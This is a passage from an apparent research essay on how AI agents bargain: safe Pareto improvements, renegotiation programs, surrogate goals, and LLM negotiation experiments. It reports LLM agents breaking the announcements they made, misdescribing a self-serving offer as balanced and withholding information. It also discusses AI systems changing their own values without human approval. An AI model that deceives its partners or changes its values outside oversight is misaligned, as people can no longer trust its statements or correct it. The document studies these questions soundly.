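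The running example suggests that an impartiality norm could prevent most lost deals. Suppose that without one, Ana can bind herself to a demand for 95 units and Ben to one for 60, and that they split the difference if both wait. In the equilibrium where both randomise, Ana binds herself about 85 per cent of the time and Ben about 41 per cent, and they lose about a third of their deals. Now suppose both specifications allow only the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria. The most extreme demands are then 62.5 and 50, so Ana and Ben have much less to gain by moving first, and in the corresponding equilibrium they lose one deal in 63.

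This works only if the specification names the criteria. A general promise of impartiality would also allow the utilitarian criterion, which permits any split that uses all the server time. Each side must also be able to verify that the other's agent follows its specification.

DiGiovanni's model leaves out the strategic choices of the human developers who write the specifications. If Ana's developer publishes a specification that allows only the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion before Ben's developer has chosen, Ana gets the same advantage as if she had committed first, and her developer can present the move as transparency. Ben's developer can guard against this by publishing early too, but if both specifications come out on the same day, they may name different criteria.

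## Limiting the loss when announced standards still clash

Suppose both specifications come out on the same day and commit Ana's agent to the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion and Ben's to the Nash criterion. Ana's agent then demands 62.5 units and Ben's demands 50, which is more than the 100 available, so both get nothing. Their developers could have limited this loss by also publishing what each agent will do if the demands clash. For example, both could state that after a clash Ana will take 50 units and Ben 37.5, the amount each would have got by accepting the other's demand. They would then waste 12.5 units instead of 100, and neither would have to accept the other's idea of fairness.

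### Improvements that need no agreement on fairness

DiGiovanni and colleagues study such fallbacks in what they call the scheduling game. Ana and Ben each have an AI assistant, and the assistants must arrange a meeting in one of three time slots. If they pick different slots, there is no meeting (Ana's payoff first):

| | Ben picks slot 1 | Ben picks slot 2 | Ben picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
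| **Ana picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the contract game with a third option, which gives each side only what it would get from the other's favourite.

Ana and Ben could agree to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, which would give each 2 on average. But if Ana is confident that Ben will give in, she expects nearly 3 and will refuse, and Ben may refuse for the same reason. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, when each side expects to win, no single outcome looks better to both than bargaining. A party may also claim, as a tactic, that it expects to win.

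Ana and Ben have less reason to refuse a different agreement, in which they bargain exactly as before but meet in slot 3 if the assistants pick different slots. If one of them is right that the other will give in, that person still gets 3. If both are wrong, each gets 1 instead of nothing. They can accept this without agreeing on who would have won, how likely a clash was or which slot is fair.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. The term comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022). In its example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can send the army or only the country's leader. A country always does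 better by sending the army, so both commissions will send it. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

Although the two parliaments can't say how likely war is, they can publicly instruct their commissions to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions' choice then has the same structure as before, so they should make it the same way, but a clash now does no harm. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

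### The renegotiation program

DiGiovanni and colleagues let the assistants be programs that read each other's code before picking a slot. This doesn't prevent a clash by itself. Ben's program might be "pick slot 1 if Ana's code is exactly 'always slot 1', and otherwise pick slot 2". Suppose Ana thinks there is more than a one-third chance that Ben submits this program, and otherwise expects "always slot 2". She does best to submit "always slot 1", which gets her 3 if Ben's program picks slot 1, while "always slot 2" would get her only 1. If Ben reasons the same way about her, he submits "always slot 2", and both get nothing.

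A renegotiation program adds a second stage to the program a party would otherwise have used, which becomes its default program. The second stage contains a renegotiation function, which takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both sides. Suppose both sides' functions replace every clash with slot 3. Ana's program then runs as follows:

| Line | What Ana's program does | What happens here |
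|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether Ben's program is also a renegotiation program | It is |
| 2 | Works out what the two default programs would do against each other | Slot 1 against slot 2, worth (0, 0) |
| 3 | Checks whether both functions replace that outcome with the same one | Both return slot 3 |
| 4 | If so, plays Ana's part of the new outcome | Ana picks slot 3 |
| 5–6 | If not, plays Ana's part of the outcome from line 2 | Not reached |
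| 7–8 | If Ben's program is not a renegotiation program, runs Ana's default against it | Not reached |

Ben's program runs the same steps and also picks slot 3, so they end at (1, 1) instead of (0, 0). Ana's default is still slot 1, so if Ben won't renegotiate or proposes a different replacement, her program demands slot 1, just as it would have without the second stage. She therefore loses nothing by adding the stage, as long as Ben's program doesn't treat her worse for it.

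### How far each side should be willing to fall back

Line 3 requires an exact match, so if Ana's function replaces a clash with slot 1 and Ben's replaces it with slot 2, they still end up at (0, 0). DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore built a second program, in which each side names a conditional set of acceptable replacements and a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

Suppose Ana accepts slots 1 and 3, and Ben accepts slots 2 and 3. Slot 3 is the only one they both accept, and it gives each a payoff of 1. If Ben also accepts slot 1, the rule picks slot 1, because it is better for Ana than slot 3 and no worse for Ben. Ana can therefore accept slot 3 without losing slot 1 when Ben would agree to it.

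If she also accepted a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, she would tempt Ben to refuse slot 1 and hold out for the toss, just as her drop from 55 to 50 units tempted him to refuse 55. Slot 3 doesn't tempt him to refuse slot 1, because it is worth no more to him.

As in the contract game, the Pareto meet minimum (each side's payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least) is (1, 1). DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each side expects to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate at least to this point. If both are willing, each gets at least its payoff at that minimum. A side may be indifferent between being willing and refusing, so they also assume that a side accepts more outcomes whenever it expects to do no worse by accepting them.

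The proof specifies which outcomes each side should add to its set. Suppose bargaining would otherwise give Ana *a* and Ben *b*, and their minimums are *m* and *n*. Ana adds the outcomes that give Ben exactly the larger of *b* and *n*, and her at least the larger of *a* and *m*. After a clash in the scheduling game, she adds everything from (1, 1) to (3, 1), including lotteries between slots. Ben adds everything from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Their additions have only (1, 1) in common, so they can always settle on it.

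Rabin proved the same minimum for long conversations, but only if each side is right about what the other will do. Here each side can be badly wrong. The result depends instead on three other conditions, which Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024):

- Each side can verify the other's commitment, for instance by reading its code. Both also know all the payoffs.
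- The sides commit independently, and neither takes its own choice as a clue to what the other will choose.
- Neither side expects the other to bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate.

The last condition is easy to violate by accident. Ben's yielding program gives way only to code that is exactly "always slot 1". If Ana puts that instruction inside a renegotiation program, her code no longer matches, so Ben's program picks slot 2 and she gets nothing instead of 3. To satisfy the condition, Ben's program would have to recognise the default inside Ana's program and respond to it.

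### Why the guarantee stops there

Suppose Ana is certain that Ben will accept slot 1 once they renegotiate. She then has no reason to accept anything that gives him more than 1. If Ben is just as certain that she will accept slot 2, they meet at slot 3 and get 1 each, although a coin toss would have given them 2 each on average. Both are wrong, but their beliefs satisfy all three conditions, so these conditions can't guarantee more than the minimum.

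DiGiovanni and colleagues also considered several rounds of renegotiation, each of which must leave both sides strictly better off, but this barely helps. If Ana believes that Ben will eventually accept an outcome that gives her 2.9, she plans to concede only 0.1 to him over all the rounds. If Ben plans the same, they finish at 1.1 each. For any number of rounds, some beliefs leave the parties arbitrarily close to the minimum. This holds generally in bargaining problems where the two sides can't both get their best outcome.

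The guarantee is worth most when a clash is much worse than complete surrender. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, the guarantee rules annihilation out. It helps Ana and Ben much less in dividing their server time. The minimum leaves Ben with nothing unless they have already narrowed the choice to the two splits their criteria select.

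### When a fallback encourages higher demands

A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off than if the parties' chosen strategies had been carried out without it. But a party that expects a clash to be less harmful may choose a more aggressive strategy. With a fallback in place, Ana gets 50 units from a clash, as much as she would get by giving way, so she can't lose by binding herself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion. Ben can't lose by binding himself to the Nash criterion either.

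The table shows average payoffs in the scheduling game and in the choice between binding first and waiting. The first column uses the equilibrium in which both sides randomise, and the second keeps the same probabilities but adds the fallback.

| | No fallback | Fallback, same demands | Fallback, both always insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling game, each side | 0.75 | 1.375 | 1 |
| Server time, Ana | 55.6 | 56.3 | 50 |
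| Server time, Ben | 42.9 | 43.5 | 37.5 |

Clashes are common in the scheduling game, so the fallback helps on average even if it makes both sides insist every time. In the dispute over server time, only one pair in 63 would have clashed, so each side gains less than one unit from the fallback if demands stay the same, but loses more than five if both start to insist.

One remedy is to make the bargainer treat a clash as if it would still do its full damage, as the two parliaments did. An agent can do something similar with a surrogate goal. It designs its successor to care about something new and otherwise unimportant, so that opponents threaten that instead of what the agent originally valued. The successor takes the threat just as seriously, so it should concede neither more nor less than before. Oesterheld proposed this in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals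 and safe Pareto improvements*.

People who bargain for themselves can't easily prove that they have taken on new goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes a method that others can check afterwards. In its example, two countries can each claim a disputed seaway by sending the navy or making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they go to war.

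The countries write down their choices instead of acting on them, reveal them together and carry out the lottery they have agreed on for that combination. The lotteries still give the winner 5, but they raise the loser's payoff to 2 and the value of joint control to 3.2, and they reduce the loss from a clash. This is possible because the lotteries include outcomes with a larger total payoff, which neither country would risk aiming for alone. Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries' incentives stay the same.

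This doesn't work in the scheduling game. The payoffs from slots 1 and 2 are already Pareto-optimal, so they can't rise, and a formula of this kind that leaves 3 and 1 unchanged must also leave 0 unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) get around this by bringing in an outsider. Ana and Ben could commit to meet in slot 1 even after a clash, but to pay the meeting's whole value of 4 to whoever holds a contract that they sell in advance.

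A buyer who expects a clash 62.5 per cent of the time would pay up to 2.5 for the contract. If Ana and Ben split that sum, each averages 2 instead of 0.75. They still lose as much from a clash as before, so they have no new reason to insist. However, the method works only if money can compensate both sides and neither learns the contract's price before choosing.

### Two tests of whether demands have changed

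The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. It proposes two conditions that a party might require of the other side before agreeing to a fallback:

- *Participation independence*: an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the safe Pareto improvement.
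- *Foreknowledge independence*: an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

An agent can satisfy the first condition and fail the second. In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the other side would not. It raised its demand because it was counting on the fallback. If the other side has no fallback, the higher demand makes a conflict more likely, with nothing to limit the loss.

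Renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence when the sides commit simultaneously, because each side chooses its default without seeing the other's choice and the second stage doesn't change that default. Foreknowledge independence is harder to check. Ana can read Ben's code to see what his program demands, but she can't tell from it whether his designers would have chosen a milder default if they had expected no fallback.

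The agenda also describes a flaw in the program that uses sets. The program offers the fallback to any partner that renegotiates in this way, however aggressively. In the scheduling game, if Ben knows that Ana will accept slot 3, he can remove slot 1 from his set and hold out for slot 2. He gets at least 1 either way, but Ana's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

She could instead accept slot 3 only if Ben's program has not become more demanding because of her offer. Ben would then risk getting nothing if he removed slot 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this fix to work but has not formally confirmed it.

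### When the parties insist on different fallbacks

Two countries might agree to replace a war over territory with a lottery but disagree about the odds. Macé and colleagues imagine that one country accepts only odds that match its chance of winning the war, while the other accepts only an even chance. If neither gives way, they fight after all. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

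They reply that a party can accept whichever safe Pareto improvement the other side demands, as long as it leaves no further safe improvement possible. The party may get the smaller share of the gain, but it still avoids the war. But at least one side has to name a fallback, because two equally compliant parties would wait for each other. In symmetric disputes, a symmetric fallback may be the obvious choice. The program with sets goes further by letting each side hold out for a better fallback while still accepting the minimum.

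Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how hard the selection problem is in randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 of each size. They treated the choice between safe Pareto improvements as a bargaining problem, with the original game as the disagreement point. They measured how much of its largest possible gain each side would keep under the other's favourite improvement. Changing the representatives' goals tended to produce easier selection problems than the other methods they tested. Payments between the players made agreement harder, because they let one side take gains from the other.

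### What the agenda leaves open

The Center on Long-Term Risk does not yet know whether the guarantee holds when one side can commit first and broadcast its commitment. Its unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need simultaneous commitment, but the Center has not yet checked this carefully. If the first mover has an advantage and a party waits too long to adopt a fallback, the other side may no longer have a reason to join.

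The belief that nobody will punish renegotiation also needs more support. An agent that fears exploitation may avoid studying its partner's program in detail and check only whether the partner uses safe Pareto improvements. If the agent doesn't use them itself, it might demand more from every partner that does. Participation independence doesn't prevent this, because it constrains only agents that take part.

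Another open question is how much the parties must be able to verify. To know whether Ben has raised his demands in response to her fallback, Ana has to work out how his program would have acted if hers had been different. One question in the agenda is whether surrogate goals could make this unnecessary, since Ben might need to verify only that Ana's agent has the surrogate goal and makes all the later decisions.

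The answer may depend on which independence condition the parties need. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear than the case for participation independence. If the parties do need foreknowledge independence, an agent may have to adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment, so that whoever sets the demands also cares about the threats those demands provoke. A developer could accidentally rule this out by forbidding an AI system from ever changing its values without human approval, because the system then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal when no human is left to ask. The agenda suggests an exception for that case.

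## Testing disclosure between AI agents

Safe Pareto improvements need agents that can check each other's commitments. Language-model agents already bargain for people without this ability, using ordinary text messages that aren't binding. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Anthropic let Claude agents trade goods for about seventy people. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Researchers have begun to test what such agents gain from talking, though mostly in games that differ from Ana and Ben's dispute in some important way.

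### When everyone wants the same outcome

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play a stag hunt. Each mixed group contained Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The cooperation rate in these groups rose from 0 per cent without communication to 96.7 per cent when each player could send a single word first. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model family, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent.

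An agent can get a perfect score in the stag hunt without having any way to settle a dispute over a split, because all four players want the same outcome and need only learn that the others will go for it. A simple agent might announce the outcome it likes best and then make its best reply to what the others announced. A group of these agents always succeeds in the stag hunt, but two of them always fail in the contract game, where Ana and Ben prefer different contracts. Both say "I will insist", each believes the other, and both yield. In the dispute over server time, they would both back down and waste 12.5 units.

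Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messaging in a game where players contribute to a shared pool and can pay to punish each other. With the usual return on contributions, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens, as agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the return was two and a half times as high, everyone contributed fully and payoffs rose slightly. Counting only cooperative choices would have made both cases look like successes.

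In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested agents on the battle of the sexes, a game in which the players' interests conflict. A match paid 10 to one player and 7 to the other, and a mismatch paid nothing. In some runs, each agent could send one message before each choice. Over ten rounds without messages, pairs of GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. With messages, they improved only slightly and matched less often overall. Pairs of Llama 4 Maverick agents improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them.

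The team ran each version only ten times, so the estimates are imprecise. The effect also varied with the language, and Llama agents that played in Vietnamese did as well with messages as without them, or better. The results are weak evidence that talk does harm, but they show no jump comparable to the one in the stag hunt.

### When agents negotiate over shared resources

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) built a game closer to the Nash demand game. Two agents share a supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each has private projects that turn certain mixes of resources into points. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both place their orders at the same time. If the orders exceed the supply of any resource, neither agent scores in that round.

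Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games. The experiment used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when given all the information, so failures came from the interaction. The table gives results for the most competitive scenarios, where the best joint score was half the total the agents could have earned if each had the whole supply to itself.

| Pair | Rounds lost to incompatible orders | Share of best joint score | Rounds that reached the best joint score |
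|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 22.7% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| Sonnet with itself | 30.0% | 63.7% | 27.5% |
| Qwen with itself | 38.8% | 56.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet with GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen | 16.9% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen with Sonnet | 29.4% | 63.8% | 21.9% |

Each mixed pair lost fewer rounds than either of its models did when paired with itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits help when goals conflict. But no mixed pair reached the best joint score more often than its better model did in self-play, so the advantage came from avoiding clashes. This advantage shrank when the agents' goals were more compatible, and weaker models then began to hold back stronger ones.

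Separately trained agents did much worse together in the 2021 reinforcement-learning experiments, where they followed different norms and could not talk. The language models could talk, and nobody had given them conflicting norms, so their success in mixed pairs does not show that they could resolve a disagreement over norms.

When copies of a model placed orders in the most competitive scenarios, they avoided a clash in 69.5 per cent of rounds with talk, compared with 21.8 per cent without it. Part of the gain came from learning about the other side's projects, which Ana and Ben would not need to do because they already know the facts.

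Yao and colleagues trace the remaining losses to four failures. One is a lack of shared history, which hurt GPT-5 mini and Qwen when their partner's memory was reset after each round. Another is what they call perfunctory fairness, in which both agents order the same quantity of a resource even though their projects need different amounts. Agents split a resource equally in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and almost half of those rounds fell short of the best joint score.

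Whether an equal split is a failure depends partly on how success is measured. Yao and colleagues use the total score, as a utilitarian would. In the most competitive scenarios, the best total is about what one agent could earn with the whole supply, so reaching it can leave the other with very little. An agent that cares about equality could reasonably refuse. But equal quantities need not mean equal scores, and an agent that splits wood evenly without asking what it is for may achieve neither equality nor a high total. The agents could also have shared by taking turns at earning the higher score, but it passed from one agent to the other between consecutive rounds only 16.3 per cent of the time.

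The third failure is anchoring, or sticking to an early plan. When a round had avoided a clash but fallen short of the best score, agents with the same partner and projects repeated their orders 40.7 per cent of the time. Agents also sometimes used their first message to tell the other side what to take, before either had shared any information. Sonnet accepted 44 per cent of these proposals, Qwen 32 per cent and GPT-5 mini 21 per cent, so an agent that speaks first may gain more from some partners than from others.

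In the fourth failure, agents lose track of what they agreed. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found abandoned agreements in 41.7 per cent of the rounds lost to incompatible orders. Some agents proposed a split and then worked out their orders without referring to it. Others won acceptance for a plan and then switched to one that paid them more, which looks the same to the partner.

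To test how much of this came from missing information, the team showed Qwen and GPT-5 mini each other's projects from the start. Clashes fell from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent of rounds, and perfunctory fairness almost disappeared. But anchoring doubled from 23.1 to 46.7 per cent, and the rate of abandoned agreements barely changed, which suggests that agents can know each other's projects and still fail to settle on a plan and carry it out.

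### How much models ask for

The effect of an announcement also depends on what agents would have demanded without it. In the Nash demand game without messages, Affonso found that Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 per cent of the total and OpenAI's newest models asked for more. When two agents both ask for less than half, a useful announcement would lead them to ask for more. In Affonso's cheap talk game, one player sends a message and the other acts, so the game doesn't test whether talk makes demands compatible.

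*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar readiness to concede. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Some groups were made up of people, 216 in all. Each of the others consisted of three copies of GPT-4o, of Gemini 1.5 Pro or of a Bayesian program that estimated the other players' chip values from the offers they accepted and refused.

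In the three-colour version of the game, people captured 59 per cent of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o captured 62 per cent, but they traded differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies usually accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but they still captured the most, between 74 and 80 per cent across the versions of the game. Players could not write messages, and each kind played only against its own. Qian and colleagues warn that a tougher partner could exploit the language models' generous offers, a weakness that a test among copies would not reveal.

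### What speaking first is worth

Erdogan and colleagues provide the best evidence on speaking order. They tested ten models in a game where a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a price. Each side knew its own value for the good. In one version, the two sides knew only that a profitable deal existed, and in the other they also knew each other's value. The last message could only accept or reject, so a two-message game had one offer and one answer. The table gives the average share of the gain that GPT-5.1 sellers received in deals with another copy of the model.

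| | Seller starts | Seller responds |
|---|---|---|
| Two messages, a deal exists | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| Two messages, both values known | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| Six messages, both values known | 74.5% | 32.6% |

In two-message talks, the starter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Once it has the other side's value, it can work out how little to offer. Longer talks made the split more equal for several models, but Grok 4.7 sellers in six-message talks still received 98.7 per cent when they started and 17.4 per cent when they responded.

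These figures don't separate the value of opening the talks from the value of making the last offer. The number of messages was always even, so whoever started also made the last offer. GPT-5.1 seems to have taken advantage of the last offer. In six-message games where both values were known, 56.7 per cent of its negotiations reached the last possible offer, and in 76.5 per cent of those offers the agent asked for more than it had in its previous proposal. Measuring the value of speaking first would require an experiment that ends in some other way, for instance with simultaneous demands.

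More information produced more deals but less equal ones. With four messages, GPT-5.1 pairs agreed 93.3 per cent of the time when they knew both values, up from 70 per cent. Erdogan and colleagues score a deal 1 if it divides the gain equally and 0 if one side takes everything. The average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, and a score of 0.24 corresponds to a split of about 94 to 6.

Information can also make demands incompatible. In another of their games, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. When everyone knew all the values rather than just their ranking, every model's sellers set prices further above their costs, and most models' buyers offered less. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only the ranking, but 64.1 per cent when they knew all the values. The experimenters disclosed the facts in all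 these games, so the results don't show what agents would choose to reveal or whether others would believe them.

### Whether agents do what they announce

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-off games, none of them about bargaining. On average, the models departed from the announced action 56.6 per cent of the time. However, the experimenters assigned the announcements and covered every possible combination, including some that no sensible player would choose, so these departures are not clearly broken promises.

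A second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed this problem by letting agents write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. An agent's honesty in one game was a poor guide to its honesty in another. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, but broke it 61.9 per cent of the time in a game where one player must bear a cost for the group. Across the six games, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

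In the games where agents broke the most announcements, over 90 per cent of the departures already appeared in the agents' private plans. Some departures were unselfish. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

When the groups contained different models, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The two kinds of model earned different payoffs in all ten rounds, and neither seems to have learned how the other used language. One partner could therefore take Ana's announcement of 62.5 as a promise, while another took it as an opening bid.

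Some broken promises may result from misunderstandings. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a repeated game in which a Claude agent proposed that both sides cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another exchange, a Claude agent described mutual defection as cooperation. A test needs to distinguish an agent that changes its mind from one that has misread the game.

### Reasons for a split

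None of these experiments has agents name a fairness criterion before they make demands. The closest is a pilot study in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025), in which an agent gives reasons for a proposed split. One GPT-4 agent proposed dividing ten tokens 5–5, 6–4 or 7–3, and a second agent accepted or refused. The proposal was respectful or dismissive, with or without a clear justification.

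When the task was collaborative, the second agent accepted a 6–4 split only if the proposal was both respectful and justified. It almost always refused 7–3, and it sometimes refused even an equal split because the tone was rude. The study had only 120 runs, five for each combination, and the second agent had instructions to assess tone and justification, which partly produced the effect.

The proposer's instructions fixed the split, and the proposer then gave reasons to fit it. Ben fears that Ana has done the same when she names the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, and that she may have chosen her number first. Erdogan and colleagues report a more blatant case from a game about trading resources. A GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share of the gain from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. The partner objected, and they reached a more equal deal. Fairness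 language may help if partners check such claims, but if they accept a plausible reason without checking, it gives the speaker another way to ask for more.

### A test of four treatments

A designer could find out which of these happens with an experiment based on the division of server time. Two agents divide 100 units in each of five problems, where one agent can use at most 40, 50, 60, 80 or 100 units. Both agents know all the facts, so neither has a private limit to hide. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria give different divisions in the first four problems and the same division in the last, which serves as a control. Any clash in the control must have some cause other than a conflict between the two criteria.

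A sixth problem would detect agents that always ask for half. Both agents can use all 100 units, but each unit is worth £2 to the first agent and £1 to the second. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria still give each agent 50 units. Equalising the money each receives requires giving 33.3 units to the first agent and 66.7 to the second, while maximising their combined money requires giving every unit to the first.

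The agents should come from separate teams that use different models, write their own instructions and don't discuss the task with each other. If one person writes all the instructions, the agents may share a convention that they would not share with agents built by other people. Each team should earn money according to its own agent's gains, and no team should know which role its agent will have. Teams should also test each agent against a copy of itself, to see how much the results differ from those between separately built agents.

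The experiment compares four treatments:

1. The agents send no message.
2. Each agent states the number of units it will demand.
3. Each agent states the set of splits it would accept.
4. Each agent names a fairness criterion.

In each of the last three treatments, the agent with the limit speaks first in a third of the games, the other agent speaks first in a third, and both speak at once in the rest. With the silent treatment, this makes ten conditions. Every game ends with simultaneous demands, so neither agent has the advantage of making the last offer. The statements are not binding.

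The software should require agents to make a statement in the right form, because an agent allowed to stay silent might do so for no strategic reason. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found that several capable models withheld useful information even when sharing it was free and they had been told to maximise the group's revenue. The software should also display the split that each criterion selects, so that nobody mistakes an arithmetic error for a broken promise.

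Six agents form 15 mixed pairs. If each pair plays all six problems in both roles three times, there are 540 games per condition and 5,400 in total. If the games were independent, this would be enough to detect a fall in clashes from 40 to 30 per cent more than nine times in ten. Games between the same two agents are not fully independent, so the results for each pair matter as well as the average. A new version of a model needs a new test because it may behave differently. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano.

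### What to measure

The main measure is how often the demands are incompatible. The experiment should also record how many units go unclaimed, because agents can avoid clashes by asking for too little. To see who gains, the designer compares each agent's average payoff when it speaks first, when it speaks second and when nobody speaks.

An agent that announces a demand or criterion keeps its word if its final demand matches the announcement. The direction of any mismatch matters, because an agent that asks for less than it announced does its partner no harm. Announcing a set of acceptable splits requires a different check. In some extra games, the software could offer the agent one split just inside its set and another just outside. If the agent accepts both, it has overstated its minimum.

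The last measure is whether an agent's criterion changes with its role. Each agent faces the same problem in both roles, in separate conversations, and remembers nothing from one to the other. An agent that names Kalai-Smorodinsky when its partner has the limit, and Nash when it has the limit, is choosing whichever criterion gives it more. Some switches will happen by chance, so the designer should subtract the number of switches against the agent's interest from the number in its favor. An extra treatment could ask agents for their criterion before assigning roles, since learning their roles late helped people settle.

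### How to tell coordination from a first-mover advantage

Both can eliminate clashes, so the clash rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The table shows what each would look like when Ben can use at most 60 units, Ana favours Kalai-Smorodinsky and Ben favours Nash.

| Pattern | Ana speaks first | Ben speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination on the Nash split | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Coordination on the midpoint | 56.25, 43.75 | 56.25, 43.75 |
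| First-mover advantage | 62.5, 37.5 | 50, 50 |

Clashes fall whether the agents coordinate or the first speaker has the advantage, but the split depends on who speaks first only in the second case. Changing the order then moves it by up to 12.5 units. Real results will probably lie in between. For example, if Ana averages 59 units when she speaks first and 53 when she speaks second, the order decides 6 units, about half of the 12.5 in dispute.

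An announcement benefits both sides if the second speaker also earns more than in silence. If the second speaker earns less, the first speaker is gaining at their expense, even if the pair makes more deals. Under a complete first-mover advantage, Ana gets 50 units as second speaker and Ben gets 37.5, amounts each could have secured in silence by making the smaller demand.

The games in which both agents speak at once test whether the content of an announcement helps by itself, because neither agent has a head start. Simultaneous demands should achieve little, since each agent can announce the share it prefers. If simultaneous criteria reduce clashes more than simultaneous demands do, without leaving more units unclaimed, the agents are using the criteria to coordinate. If criteria help only when one agent speaks first, and agents change their criterion to suit their role, naming a criterion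 is just another way to state a demand.
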